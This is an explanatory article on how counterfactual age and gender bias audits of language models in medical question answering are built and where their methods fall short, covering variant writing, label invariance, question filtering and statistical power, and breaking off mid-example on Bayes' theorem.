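# Age and Gender Bias Audits of Language Models in Medical Question Answering: How They Work and What They Leave Unmeasured

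## What a demographic bias audit of a medical model tests

A demographic bias audit of a medical language model tests whether the model's answers differ between groups of patients. The auditor starts with a vignette, a short written patient case that ends in a question, and writes a second version that changes one demographic detail, such as "a 57-year-old man" to "a 57-year-old woman", or the age from 57 to 82. The two versions form a variant pair. The model answers both, and the auditor compares the answers. Each controlled change is called a probe, and the words that indicate the patient's demographics (a pronoun, a name, a number, or a descriptive phrase) are called the cue.

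AI-generated summaries appear at the top of 84% to 92% of health-related Google searches, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Clinicians also use AI to answer medical questions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Doximity, which sells software to doctors, had contracts covering its question-answering tool with more than 150 health systems.

### How a model answers, and why exams became the test

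A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If the text so far is a patient case and a question, the model continues it with an answer. The model processes the word "woman" in the same way as the word "fever", and either can change the probability of every token that follows. The mechanism doesn't mark one as clinical evidence and the other as a detail to ignore. The model has to learn that distinction in training, and it may have learned it for some conditions but not others.

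Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how well a model answers, and medical exams supply thousands of them. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, looked at the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% tested models on public question sets built from exams. They attribute this partly to a tendency to treat the models as if they were people. A licensing exam is a reasonable proxy for whether a human graduate is ready to practise, but they see no compelling reason to think it is one for a language model.

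MedQA was the most common dataset in their count. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, drawing on real and mock medical board exams. Its English part holds 12,723 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with four options and one correct answer. When Jin and colleagues sampled 100 of the English questions, 98 described a patient and two asked only for a fact. A typical question begins with a 27-year-old man who has pain on urination, gives his sexual history, temperature and urine test results, and asks for the most likely cause, which is chlamydia. Such questions suit a bias audit because the patient's age and sex are in the first line, where an auditor can easily change them, and the correct answer is supplied.

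In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) sent each model the question, the four options in their original order and an instruction to return one letter. The score is the share of the 1,273 test questions on which the letter matches the answer key. Guessing gives 25%, and the best system Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 scored 36.7%. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports 86.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2 in June 2023, and the top configuration in Freyer and colleagues' October 2026 runs reached 96.86%. The testing firm Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark because scores have so little room to improve (*MedQA*, 2026).

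That ceiling is partly due to the multiple-choice format. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave fourteen models questions from MedQA and similar sets with the answer options removed, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Four fixed options make answers easy for an auditor to compare, but they may keep a model on the right answer when its free-text advice would have strayed from it.

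### Why auditors look at sex and age

Human medical care differs by patients' sex and age. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an emergency-department cohort in which 60% of women and 67% of men received any pain relief, and 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, despite similar pain scores. *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department* found that women waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for their first dose, though pain scores and triage categories (which reflect how urgently patients need care and where) hardly differed. *Unequal Relief* found that women with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, were less likely to be triaged as high-urgency cases, and that men had higher odds of getting morphine even after adjustment for urgency.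 However, *Variations in Prehospital Analgesic Use Based on Pain Etiology* found that women with suspected fractures got pain relief more often than men did. On age, the systematic review *Global reach of ageism on older persons' health* covered 422 studies and found evidence of ageism in about 85% of those that dealt with denied access to care. Examples in *Ageism directed to older adults in health services* include fewer curative operations, less chemotherapy and a lower chance of getting statins or aspirin. The evidence on age is harder to interpret than the evidence on sex, since a frail patient of 88 can have sound medical reasons to skip an operation.

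A model trained on text written inside this system may reproduce its biases. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* that a model may also weaken or reverse them. Auditors can therefore use evidence of human bias to choose what to test, but not to predict the results.

### Bias and warranted difference

Some differences in a model's answers are warranted, meaning that medical evidence on age or sex justifies them, and these are not bias. For example, if a 25-year-old woman and a 25-year-old man both have sudden pain low in the abdomen, a model is right to ask for a pregnancy test only for the woman, because pregnancy, including a dangerous one outside the womb, could explain her pain but not his. Auditors try to exclude such cases. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage, excluded obstetric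 cases from the start and left 22 of its 9,368 original vignettes without a gender-swapped partner because the complaint was tied to one sex.

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) provides a set of pain vignettes to test for demographic bias. In one, a 62-year-old with a history of lung cancer has sudden back pain. Ibuprofen has not helped, and a scan finds a broken vertebra and signs that the cancer has spread. The question is whether to offer intravenous hydromorphone, a strong opioid. The case for treatment is the same for a man and a woman, so a model that would treat only the man has no medical reason for the difference.

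Q-Pain holds 55 such vignettes across five kinds of pain, with slots for the patient's name, race, gender and pronouns. A clinician with four years' experience wrote them, and two other physicians checked a random selection for credibility. In 50 of the 55, the right answer is "yes" to treatment. Logé and colleagues chose this because a model can only withhold treatment unjustly where treatment is due, and because they found it hard to write a case where "no" was clearly right for everyone without making it trivial. They filled the slots with eight race and gender combinations and gave the resulting 400 prompts to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 gave refusal an average probability of 26.1% for women and 25.2% for men. The gap is consistent but small, and the probability of refusal never reached 50%, so the model's top answer was to treat every patient. Those results are now out of date.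 In 2026, Young and Matthews ran the 50 "yes" cases and six of their own on 17 recent models, and none of their 1,386 comparisons between patients was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

### The idea underneath

The principle behind such a comparison has a name, counterfactual fairness, and Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave it a formal definition. In words, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. As a formula:

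$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

$a$ is the person's actual value of the protected attribute, such as sex, $a'$ is another possible value, and $x$ is everything else on record about the person. The subscript on the model's output, $\hat{Y}$, shows which value the person has in the scenario being considered. The probabilities account for unobserved background facts about the person. The left side is the probability of answer $y$ for this patient as she is, and the right side is the probability of the same answer had her sex been different. The two must be equal for every possible answer and every alternative value.

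Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, if a person's attribute "had been different", whatever it causes would change too. A woman who had been a man might have a different medical history, job, medicines and description of symptoms in the notes. An auditor who changes only "woman" to "man" leaves all of that as it was, so swapping the word is a narrow stand-in for changing the person. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to text in this reduced form in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, explaining that they changed identity words "rather than the actual identities of individuals". Their opening example was a filter for abusive comments that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They also noted that some swaps should change the output, and called these asymmetric counterfactuals, which in medicine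 are the warranted differences.

The reduced form allows a controlled comparison. Researchers cannot observe the same patient going through the same emergency department once as each sex, but they can give a model both versions of a vignette within seconds. Because the rest of the text is identical, a difference that recurs must come from the swapped words. McCalla and colleagues add that this design cannot show why the model responded to those words.

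### One audit from start to finish

Auditors write the question variants, check that the correct answer is the same for all of them (an assumption known as label invariance), and score the model's answers. *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2023), an early audit on MedQA questions, includes all three steps in a simple form.

Shaier and colleagues extracted 100 vignettes from MedQA, and two medical experts verified that the answer to each did not depend on the patient's sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation. A script then masked every word that revealed gender, including "wife" and "boyfriend". Filling the masks with "patient" and "they" produced a neutral baseline, such as a 23-year-old patient who sees a psychiatrist about anxiety over a new job. Filling them with demographic cues produced variants such as a 23-year-old female, a Black patient,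 a patient named Tom, a bisexual female, and a Hispanic female named Guadalupe, with names taken from Q-Pain. All the combinations together turned the 100 vignettes into 16,700 questions. The patient's age stayed the same in every version of a vignette, so the audit did not test for age bias.

Two systems answered the questions. BioLinkBERT was trained on the abstracts of biomedical papers. QAGNN combined a language model with a knowledge graph, a database of about 10,000 medical concepts and the links between them. Shaier and colleagues expected the graph to help because it contains no demographic information.

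The audit scored each system by its flip rate, which is how often its answer to a variant differed from its answer to the neutral baseline. To measure the effect of a harmless edit, the audit also replaced "patient" with "person" in the first sentence and calculated the flip rate again.

| Change to the neutral question | QAGNN, answers changed | BioLinkBERT, answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| "patient" becomes "person" | 2% | 2% |
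| Patient is male | 6% | 6% |
| Patient is female | 7% | 6% |
| Gender, ethnicity and name together (highest result) | 15% | 11.9% |
| Patient is a gay woman | 9% | 23% |

The figures people quote from this audit, 15% and 23%, both come from combined cues. Gender cues alone changed 6% to 7% of answers.

In the row for female patients, QAGNN got 40% of the neutral questions right and 40% of the female versions right, so the accuracy gap, meaning the difference between two groups in the share of correct answers, was zero. Seven of the hundred answers still changed between versions. Three went from right to wrong, three from wrong to right, and one from one wrong option to another. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed these changes.

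The 23% is far above anything the harmless edit produced, but the gender result is less certain. With 100 vignettes, 2% is two questions and 6% is six, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The control was also a smaller edit, changing one word in one sentence, while the gender variants replaced pronouns throughout. Both systems got about six in ten questions wrong, which suggests that many of their answers were close to guesses and easily changed. Current chat models add a further complication because they can change an answer when the same prompt is run again.

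Both systems are long out of date. Each had roughly 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scored about 40% on questions where the best models now score above 95%, so their flip rates don't show how a model bought by a hospital today would behave. Later audits still use the same basic design. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) starts from 2,000 medical questions, has physicians mark the clinically decisive phrases in each, and produces "he", "she" and "they" versions that keep those phrases. The EQUITRIAGE audit uses 9,346 variant pairs built from hospital records. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) returned to MedQA and tested six models on 150 questions with a demographic prefix added. The prefix always described a 45-year-old patient, even when the question gave a different age, so a prompt could give the patient's age as 45 in the first line and 27 in the second.

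## How the age and gender variants are written

Nearly every edit to a patient's age or gender affects something else in the text, so clean variants are harder to write than they look. If an edit leaves the patient with two different ages, for example, the prompt mostly tests how the model handles a contradiction. The table shows six common methods applied to one invented case.

| Method | Text the model receives |
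|---|---|
| None (original) | A 57-year-old man has chest pain. His wife drove him to the hospital. |
| Swap nouns and pronouns | A 57-year-old woman has chest pain. Her husband drove her to the hospital. |
| Neutralise, then insert a gender | A 57-year-old patient has chest pain. Their spouse drove them to the hospital. → A 57-year-old female patient has chest pain. Her spouse drove her to the hospital. |
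| Add a first name | Susan is a 57-year-old patient with chest pain. Susan's spouse drove them to the hospital. |
| Shift the age by a rule (here, add 15) | A 72-year-old man has chest pain. His wife drove him to the hospital. |
| Draw the age from a band (here, 75 to 84) | A 78-year-old man has chest pain. His wife drove him to the hospital. |
| Put a sentence in front | The patient is a woman. A 57-year-old patient has chest pain. Their spouse drove them to the hospital. |

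### Changing the gender

The smallest edit is to swap nouns and pronouns. Ahmed and Sadka's *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral* uses a script that changes "man" to "woman" and "his" to "her" in MedQA questions, leaving the symptoms, test results and sentence order unchanged. Swapping in the other direction is a little harder because "her" has to become "his" in some sentences and "him" in others. If a script changes only the words for the patient, "his wife" also becomes "her wife", which alters the patient's apparent sexual orientation along with the gender. Avoiding that takes a second edit, from "wife" to "husband".

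Other auditors, like Shaier and colleagues, first remove the patient's gender and then add one. *AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer who notices ringing in "his ear" after chemotherapy. The neutral version describes a 67-year-old patient with ringing in "their ear", and the male and female versions are both written from that text. This has an advantage over a plain swap, where one version in each pair keeps the exam's own wording. A model may have seen that wording in training, because MedQA has been public since 2020, but it can't have seen the swapped version. The neutral version also gives the auditor a baseline, which helps show whether the model's results changed on the male version or the female one. However, the neutral text reads slightly oddly, since doctors rarely write about a patient of unknown gender and "they" can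 suggest more than one person. This did little harm in Xiao and colleagues' tests, where none of the five models differed significantly between the original and the neutral questions.

A first name can signal gender without any noun or pronoun, but it also suggests race and social class. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses names from three published lists, with 50 names for each combination of race (Black or White) and gender. A name can also affect how old the patient seems. The lists include both Mable and Oakleigh, which most Americans would place generations apart. Using many names for each group averages out the associations of any single name, but not associations shared by a whole list.

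Models can also fail to infer what a name is meant to signal. Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 prompts from users with typically Black names and asked it for the user's race. It answered "Black" for 9% to 36% of the prompts, depending on the list of names, and for 99% when the prompt stated the race outright. They didn't run this check for gender, which a name probably signals more clearly. Still, an auditor who finds no difference between the answers for "Susan" and "Robert" needs to know whether the model linked the names to a gender.

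### Changing the age

Ages are numbers, so a script can shift them by a rule. Ahmed and Sadka's rule adds 15 to 25 years to the ages of patients under 65 and subtracts 15 from those 65 or older, so a 64-year-old becomes 79 and a 65-year-old becomes 50. If a script changes only the number, other details in the vignette may no longer fit. For example, a 9-year-old boy whose mother brings him to the doctor becomes a 29-year-old who is still called a boy and still brought in by his mother. Ahmed and Sadka's script finds ages by searching for "year-old", so it skips infants whose ages are in weeks or months.

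A rule like this gives each vignette one new age, but auditors need several to see where along the age range an answer changes. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) uses three fixed ages, 25, 38 and 65, each with both genders, plus a baseline that leaves the gender out. Three models each received one set of neurological symptoms 30 times in each of the seven versions, for 630 trials. A fixed list makes the comparison easy to read, but the result may depend on the particular ages chosen. A model could well treat 65 differently from 66 because so many guidelines and insurance rules use 65 as a threshold. Drawing a random age from a band such as 75 to 84 reduces that risk, but the size of the age change then varies from pair to pair, which adds noise.

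All three ways of changing a patient's age leave the symptoms and test results unchanged. But they alter the clinical meaning of the case more than most gender swaps do, because the likelihood of many diseases depends on age.

### Putting a sentence in front

Adding a demographic sentence to the front of the question is the easiest edit to automate. The script doesn't have to find or change anything in the case, so the original text stays intact. This is a problem when the original already describes a patient, because the two descriptions can conflict.

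*Beyond Accuracy* used six prefixes, each combining male or female with White, Black or Hispanic. The models also answered each question without a prefix, as a baseline. Their answers with a prefix differed from the baseline in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

One of the 150 questions is a statistics question about a study of lymphoma risk in people with HIV. It asks how to interpret a treatment effect that appeared only in those with low counts of a certain immune cell. The question doesn't describe an individual patient, but the script still added "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the beginning. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, gave the same answer under all six prefixes, and the audit presents this as an example of robustness.

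Another question concerns a young woman with double vision. With one prefix, the prompt began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman comes". Without a prefix, MedGemma chose answer A and mentioned in its explanation that the signs were those of a young adult. Four of the six prefixes moved it to answer B, including all three female ones. The patient is a woman, so a gender mismatch can't explain those three changes, but the false age might. At least two of the new explanations favoured a brainstem tumour, and one of them played down multiple sclerosis, which most often begins between 20 and 40. A doctor who believed the patient was 45 would also have some reason to reconsider. The audit's automated judge, GPT-4o mini, flagged both explanations as stereotyping, one about white men and one about Black women.

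*Beyond Accuracy* acknowledges that the 45-year-old prefix could come before even a case about a newborn, and treats the results as a stress test. The script should have reused any age given in the question, but the double-vision prompt shows that it didn't always do so. Questions without a patient can't show bias, so they lower the 20.3% figure, while contradictory prompts raise it.

The figure also mixes the effect of the patient's identity with the effect of adding any sentence at all, because it comes from comparing questions that have a prefix with questions that have none. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves a fair amount of randomness in the choice of each token, and the audit doesn't report an instability floor (how often an answer changes when the identical prompt runs again). Every model was tested on the same 900 comparisons, so the six models' rates should average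 20.3%. The published rates average 36%, ranging from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B, and *Beyond Accuracy* doesn't explain the difference.

The audit also measured how far the models' explanations drifted, with a score called Explanation Demographic Dissonance (EDD). For each model and question there are seven explanations, one from the baseline and six from the prefixes. A small language model converts each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The score is one minus the average similarity over all 21 pairs:

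$$\mathrm{EDD} = 1 - \frac{1}{21}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of two explanations, and the cosine is 1 when they point the same way, so seven identical explanations would score 0. Comparing explanations is sensible because a model can keep its answer and still justify it with a stereotype. However, the score barely distinguishes the two examples. The double-vision question, where four answers changed, scored 0.26. The statistics question, which had no patient and no changed answers, scored 0.22, above MedGemma's average of 0.17. Much of what EDD measures may be ordinary variation in wording.

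### Adding a background description

Xiao and colleagues argue that changing a word or two is often not enough to expose bias, so AMQA adds a short social history to each case. They compare AMQA with Counterfactual Patient Variations (CPV), a dataset built on small edits. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) created CPV in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, using difficult cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They left out cases on pregnancy and women's health and wrote male, female and neutral versions of the rest. In a second round they also varied ethnicity.

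Two older OpenAI models answered both datasets. The table gives the accuracy gap between male and female versions in percentage points.

| Audit | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Benkirane and colleagues, gender only | 0.5, women ahead | 1.5, women ahead |
| Benkirane and colleagues, gender and ethnicity | 0.4, men ahead | 0 |
| Xiao and colleagues, gender with background | 16.9, men ahead | 14.1, men ahead |

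Xiao and colleagues' comparison lists the CPV gaps only as 0.5% and 1.5%, without showing that they run in the opposite direction from the AMQA gaps. AMQA therefore didn't amplify a small disadvantage for women that CPV had already found. The CPV gaps may not be real differences. Benkirane and colleagues' gender-only figures are all multiples of half a point, which would fit a sample of 200 cases, where a gap of 1.5 points is three questions. Mentioning ethnicity removed the gap in one model and reversed it in the other.

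To build AMQA, Xiao and colleagues started with the 1,273 MedQA test questions and kept 801 in which, by their criteria, the patient's race, gender and income shouldn't affect the answer. They neutralised each question and passed it to three language models, which they call agents.

The first agent writes a three-sentence background for a patient of a given race, gender or income level. The second works the background into the neutral vignette. The third, GPT-4o mini, answers the question using the new vignette. If its answer matches the one it gave to the neutral vignette, the attempt has failed, and the first agent uses that feedback to write a new background, up to two times. Of the variants about Black patients, 13.3% changed GPT-4o mini's answer on the first attempt, another 11.4% on the second and 5.2% on the third. In each of the six groups, between 13% and 30% of variants changed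 the answer. Failed variants stay in the dataset.

Xiao and colleagues chose GPT-4o mini, a moderately capable model, for the third role because a stronger model would have changed its answer on very few variants. Four reviewers, two of them with medical training, then checked all 4,806 variants for awkward prose, changes to the clinical facts and hints at the answer. They edited fewer than 100.

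This arguably makes the test more sensitive. Real medical notes mention jobs, homes and insurance, and a bias that appears only in some contexts could still harm patients. The gaps also appeared in models that weren't used to select the variants. Among the five models in the main benchmark, the gap between men and women ranged from 10.9 points for GPT-4.1 to 28.1 for Qwen-Max. If the rewriting had only exploited quirks of GPT-4o mini, other models should have been largely unaffected.

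The procedure may instead select for failures and add content that causes them. GPT-4o mini showed gaps of 32 to 43 points across race, gender and income, larger than any other model's. Some of that is probably due to selection, since its own mistakes determined which backgrounds were kept, although a weaker model might also be easier to mislead.

The bigger problem is that the instructions to the first agent include the correct answer and an "attack direction". A favourable direction means the background should make the correct answer more likely. An unfavourable one means it should make a wrong answer more likely, where possible by hinting at another diagnosis, without altering the medical evidence. Xiao and colleagues don't say which gender got which direction, but they do say they expected men to benefit and women to lose out, and the results are very lopsided. GPT-4.1 answered only the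 male version correctly in 13.3% of pairs and only the female version correctly in 2.4%, a figure calculated from the 10.9-point gap. If the female backgrounds were the unfavourable ones, the gap measures how well one model can mislead another, and nobody can tell how much of it is due to gender.

The bladder cancer question asks how cisplatin, the drug that damaged the patient's hearing, produces its benefit. The answer is that it cross-links the DNA of cancer cells. In the published race pair, the added text says that the White man is heterosexual, lives in an affluent suburb and had a hearing test before treatment. The Black man is bisexual, lives in a low-income area, is confused about his treatment and couldn't get certain standard drug regimens because of his insurance. So a pair meant to vary race also varies sexual orientation, income and quality of care.

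Some of this is clinical information. A hearing test before chemotherapy points towards cisplatin, which can harm hearing, while missing out on standard regimens points slightly away from it. GPT-4o named cisplatin both times, but for the Black patient it gave the mechanism that damages the ear instead of the one that kills the tumour. The wording of the question had also changed, even though the second agent had instructions to leave the final sentence alone.

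Xiao and colleagues' results show that social details with no bearing on the diagnosis can make models fail exam questions they'd otherwise get right. That is a real weakness, but 14 to 17 points is far too high to accept as a measure of gender bias. Removing gender from the original questions made no significant difference to any of the five models, so the effect must depend on the added text. A simple check would be to change only the gender words in each female background to male ones and rerun the question. If the model still gets it wrong, its mistake had little to do with the patient being a woman.

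The dataset is now called FairMedQA, and *Replication Package for Creating the FairMedQA Benchmark* (2026) keeps the design of 801 cases, each with a neutral version and six variants.

### When two cues for the same gender disagree

The comparison between CPV and AMQA is imperfect because the two datasets use different questions. Tonneau and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the cue, in 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Users asked for medical, salary or legal advice. In a typical medical prompt, the user described two days of unexplained weight loss and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether to see a doctor.

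One study signalled the user's gender in three ways: a note in the prompt with a first name, a note that stated the gender, and an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real man or woman. For race, it also rewrote the question in African American English. The study tested three models on three tasks. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one pair of cues gave opposite results for gender, with one putting women ahead and the other men, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 22.6% of the time.

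These reversals involve very small differences in the medical questions. The rate at which a model advised women to see a doctor was always within 2.3% of the rate for men, whichever cue indicated gender. The type of cue mattered much more than gender did. In a smaller set of repeated runs, GPT-5.2 answered yes to between 72% and 92% of the medical questions, depending on the cue. Repeating the same prompts changed those averages by little more than a percentage point, so randomness can't explain the spread.

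Part of the reason is that adding a cue also adds other text. An earlier conversation made the prompts four to seven times as long and much more polite, and it had almost no bearing on whether the model recognised who the user was. GPT-5.2 identified Black users as Black in about 0.2% of prompts after such a conversation. Tonneau and colleagues found that a prompt's reading level predicted the response in all nine combinations.

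The fair comparison in an audit is therefore between a man and a woman introduced in the same way. Comparing a prompt that has a cue with one that has none, which is how *Beyond Accuracy* got its 20.3%, may mostly measure the effect of the cue itself. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people actually use and reporting each result and the range instead of a single pooled number.

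In their data, names never disagreed with the majority on gender, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that names are the safest choice, because three of the cues in the vote were name lists that behaved almost identically. The prompts also came from users asking about themselves. The choice of cue may matter less in a vignette, which describes someone else in the third person and usually gives far more clinical detail.

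## Deciding when the answer should stay the same

An auditor who counts a changed answer against a model assumes label invariance, meaning that the right answer is the same for both patients. If this assumption holds and the model gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong. If it fails, a model that gives both patients the same answer must be wrong about at least one of them, yet the auditor would penalize the model for changing its answer.

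In an invented test question, a 45-year-old man has iron-deficiency anaemia and no other symptoms, and the model must choose the next step. The answer key has "colonoscopy", because doctors usually look for hidden bleeding in the gut when a man has this condition. In a woman of that age, periods are the most likely cause, so doctors ask about them first. A script that swaps the patient's gender still keeps "colonoscopy" as the right answer. A model that recommends it for the man and asks the woman about her periods therefore loses a mark and looks biased, while a model that ignores the patient's sex gets full marks.

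Models may well treat groups the same when they should treat them differently. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when groups should be treated differently. One example is the US military draft, which applies to men and not to women. The paper found that this ability is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods for reducing bias may make it worse. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models can often recognise the relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment because it's simpler. Having models identify the differences that matter before deciding improved results across ten models. An audit that assumes the correct answer is the same for every group can't detect this shortcut, because it always rewards equal treatment.

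### How auditors filter the questions

Auditors therefore try to keep only the questions whose answers don't depend on the detail they plan to change. For *DiversityMedQA*, Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to filter the questions, giving it worked examples and prompting it to reason step by step about whether changing the patient's gender would affect the clinical outcome. This left 671 of the 1,273 MedQA test questions. Manual cleaning cut these to 540, and 501 questions from the training set, filtered in the same way, brought the total to 1,041. The team included no medical professionals, and they acknowledge that some gender-specific questions may remain.

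GPT-4 probably also dropped some suitable questions. Xiao and colleagues' filter for AMQA, which covered race and income as well as gender, kept 801 of the same questions, so it must have passed at least 130 that GPT-4 rejected on gender alone. Using GPT-4 as the filter is also circular. If it wrongly treats a disease as different in women, it will rate a question about that disease as dependent on gender and remove it. Such questions would be among the most likely to expose bias in GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were two of the five models tested.

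Across five models and three ways of scoring, no difference between the male and female versions was statistically significant (every p-value was at least 0.41). GPT-4o got 87.6% of the male versions and 88.2% of the female versions right. The largest gap was 1.7 points, in Llama 3 8B, which did better on the female versions. All five models have long been superseded, so these results are not evidence about current systems.

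Some answers also changed even though accuracy was equal. Of the questions GPT-4o got wrong in at least one version, it got only 57% wrong in both the original and the gender-swapped text. Some of the other 43% will be random variation, which Rawat and colleagues didn't measure separately. They noticed that words of distress, such as "crying" or "clutching abdomen", led to different answers for men and women, mainly in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. *MEDEQUALQA* later found that changing only the pronouns could shift the reasoning behind a diagnosis even when the diagnosis stayed the same.

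Filtering cases with a list of banned words takes less computation than having a model judge them, and the list is easier to inspect. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of triage advice, used such a list to exclude cases that mention topics such as pregnancy, sex organs, certain cancers and hormones. But the list includes "period" and "ultrasound", so a literal match would drop a patient who had been ill for a two-week period or had an ultrasound of the liver. It would keep the 45-year-old with anaemia, because the only words in that vignette that refer to sex are the ones the auditor will swap. It would also keep a case of lupus, which is several times more common in women than in men.

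Ahmed and Sadka screened questions without checking clinical relevance. Their dataset, MedQA-Demog, keeps the 1,129 of 1,272 MedQA questions that contain "year-old", the phrase their script uses to find an age. A question about a 28-year-old woman at 30 weeks' gestation would pass, and the gender swap would change the patient to a man at 30 weeks' gestation. *Beyond Accuracy* applied no filter to its 150 questions, and notes that a changed answer isn't automatically unfair when demographic information can be clinically relevant.

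| Audit | How it chose the questions | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shaier and colleagues | Two medical experts checked each one | 100 |
| Rawat and colleagues | GPT-4 judged whether gender mattered | 671 of 1,273 (53%) |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gender, race and income shouldn't affect the answer | 801 of 1,273 (63%) |
| Ahmed and Sadka | Search for "year-old" | 1,129 of 1,272 (89%) |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | No filter | 150 of 150 |

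### What a copied answer key can show

Ahmed and Sadka report "100% label invariance" for MedQA-Demog. Their check confirmed that the index of the correct option matched the original in every variant. But their script copies that index, so the check would give 100% even if the edit deleted all the symptoms from the case. Their introduction also mentions a manual check in which more than 95% of the altered questions kept their meaning and their correct answer. It doesn't give a sample size, and up to 5% of the labels could still be wrong.

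The age rule can change which answer is best. It adds 20 years to patients under 18, 25 years to those aged 18 to 39 and 15 years to those aged 40 to 64, and it subtracts 15 years from those aged 65 and over. An exam question might describe a four-year-old with a painless lump in the abdomen that a scan shows to be a solid kidney tumour. The answer is Wilms tumour, the usual kidney cancer of early childhood. The rule makes the patient 24. Wilms tumour is very rare in adults, so renal cell carcinoma, the usual adult kidney cancer, becomes the better answer. The answer key still lists Wilms tumour, so the audit marks down a model that takes account of the new age.

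Ahmed and Sadka tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the originals and on three sets of variants.

| Version | Correct answers | Accuracy | Change in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 543 of 1,272 | 42.7% | | |
| Gender swapped | 454 of 1,129 | 40.2% | −2.5 | 0.219 |
| Race or ethnicity changed | 458 of 1,129 | 40.6% | −2.1 | 0.293 |
| Age shifted | 437 of 1,129 | 38.7% | −4.0 | 0.048 |

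The p-value for age rises to 0.143 after correction for three comparisons, and Ahmed and Sadka conclude that the model is demographically neutral. However, the score on the original questions includes 143 that have no variants, so the original and variant scores cover different sets of questions. Limiting the original score to the 1,129 questions with variants would have fixed this.

They also calculate a minimum detectable effect of about 0.057, meaning that the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5.7 percentage points. They argue that the model must be stable because every observed gap was smaller than this. That doesn't follow, because a test that can't reliably detect a gap can't show that the gap is absent. With these sample sizes, the test would miss a true drop of four points about half the time, even before the correction.

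The null result is even less informative because the model is weak. A model that could work out 24% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 43%, which is what Mistral 7B scored. If swapping the gender spoiled one in ten of the answers it could work out, accuracy would fall by only about two points. The result does make a very large effect unlikely, since the 95% interval for gender runs from a 6.5-point drop to a 1.5-point gain, but it doesn't show that a stronger model, which uses more of the information in the case, would be equally stable. The same design would also be more sensitive with a better model, with a minimum detectable effect of about two points for one that gets 96% right.

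Another analysis in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the table. It splits the questions by whether the model got the original right, and counts only 330 of 1,272 (26%) as correct, which is close to guessing. The model had got 833 of the questions with variants wrong, and it got none of them right after any of the three edits. These figures imply an accuracy of about 26% on the gender-swapped questions, compared with 40.2% in the main results. Ahmed and Sadka don't explain the discrepancy. They tested the model at two temperatures, so the two analyses may come from different runs. A model that chose the same letter almost every time would also show near-perfect stability at chance accuracy.

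Even a good score on the age variants would be hard to interpret. Ahmed and Sadka classify a gap of 10 points or more as "high bias". If changing the patient's age changed the correct answer to one question in eight, a doctor who answered every question correctly would lose 12.5 points against the copied answer key and be classed as highly biased.

### Why age is harder to hold constant than gender

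Whether an age change alters the right answer depends on how strong the rest of the evidence is. Bayes' theorem makes this precise. Suppose a patient has chest pain on exertion and only two causes are possible, heart disease ($H$) and a muscle strain ($S$). With $x$ for the symptoms and $a$ for the age:

$$\frac{P(H \mid x, a)}{P(S \mid x, a)} = \frac{P(x \mid H)}{P(x \mid S)} \times \frac{P(H \mid a)}{P(S \mid a)}$$

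The left side is the odds of heart disease after hearing the symptoms. On the right, the first ratio measures how strongly the symptoms point to heart disease, and the second is the odds at that age before hearing them. The numbers in the table are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| For 1,000 patients with one cause or the other | Age 25 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Have heart disease | 10 | 400 |
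| Have a muscle strain | 990 | 600 |
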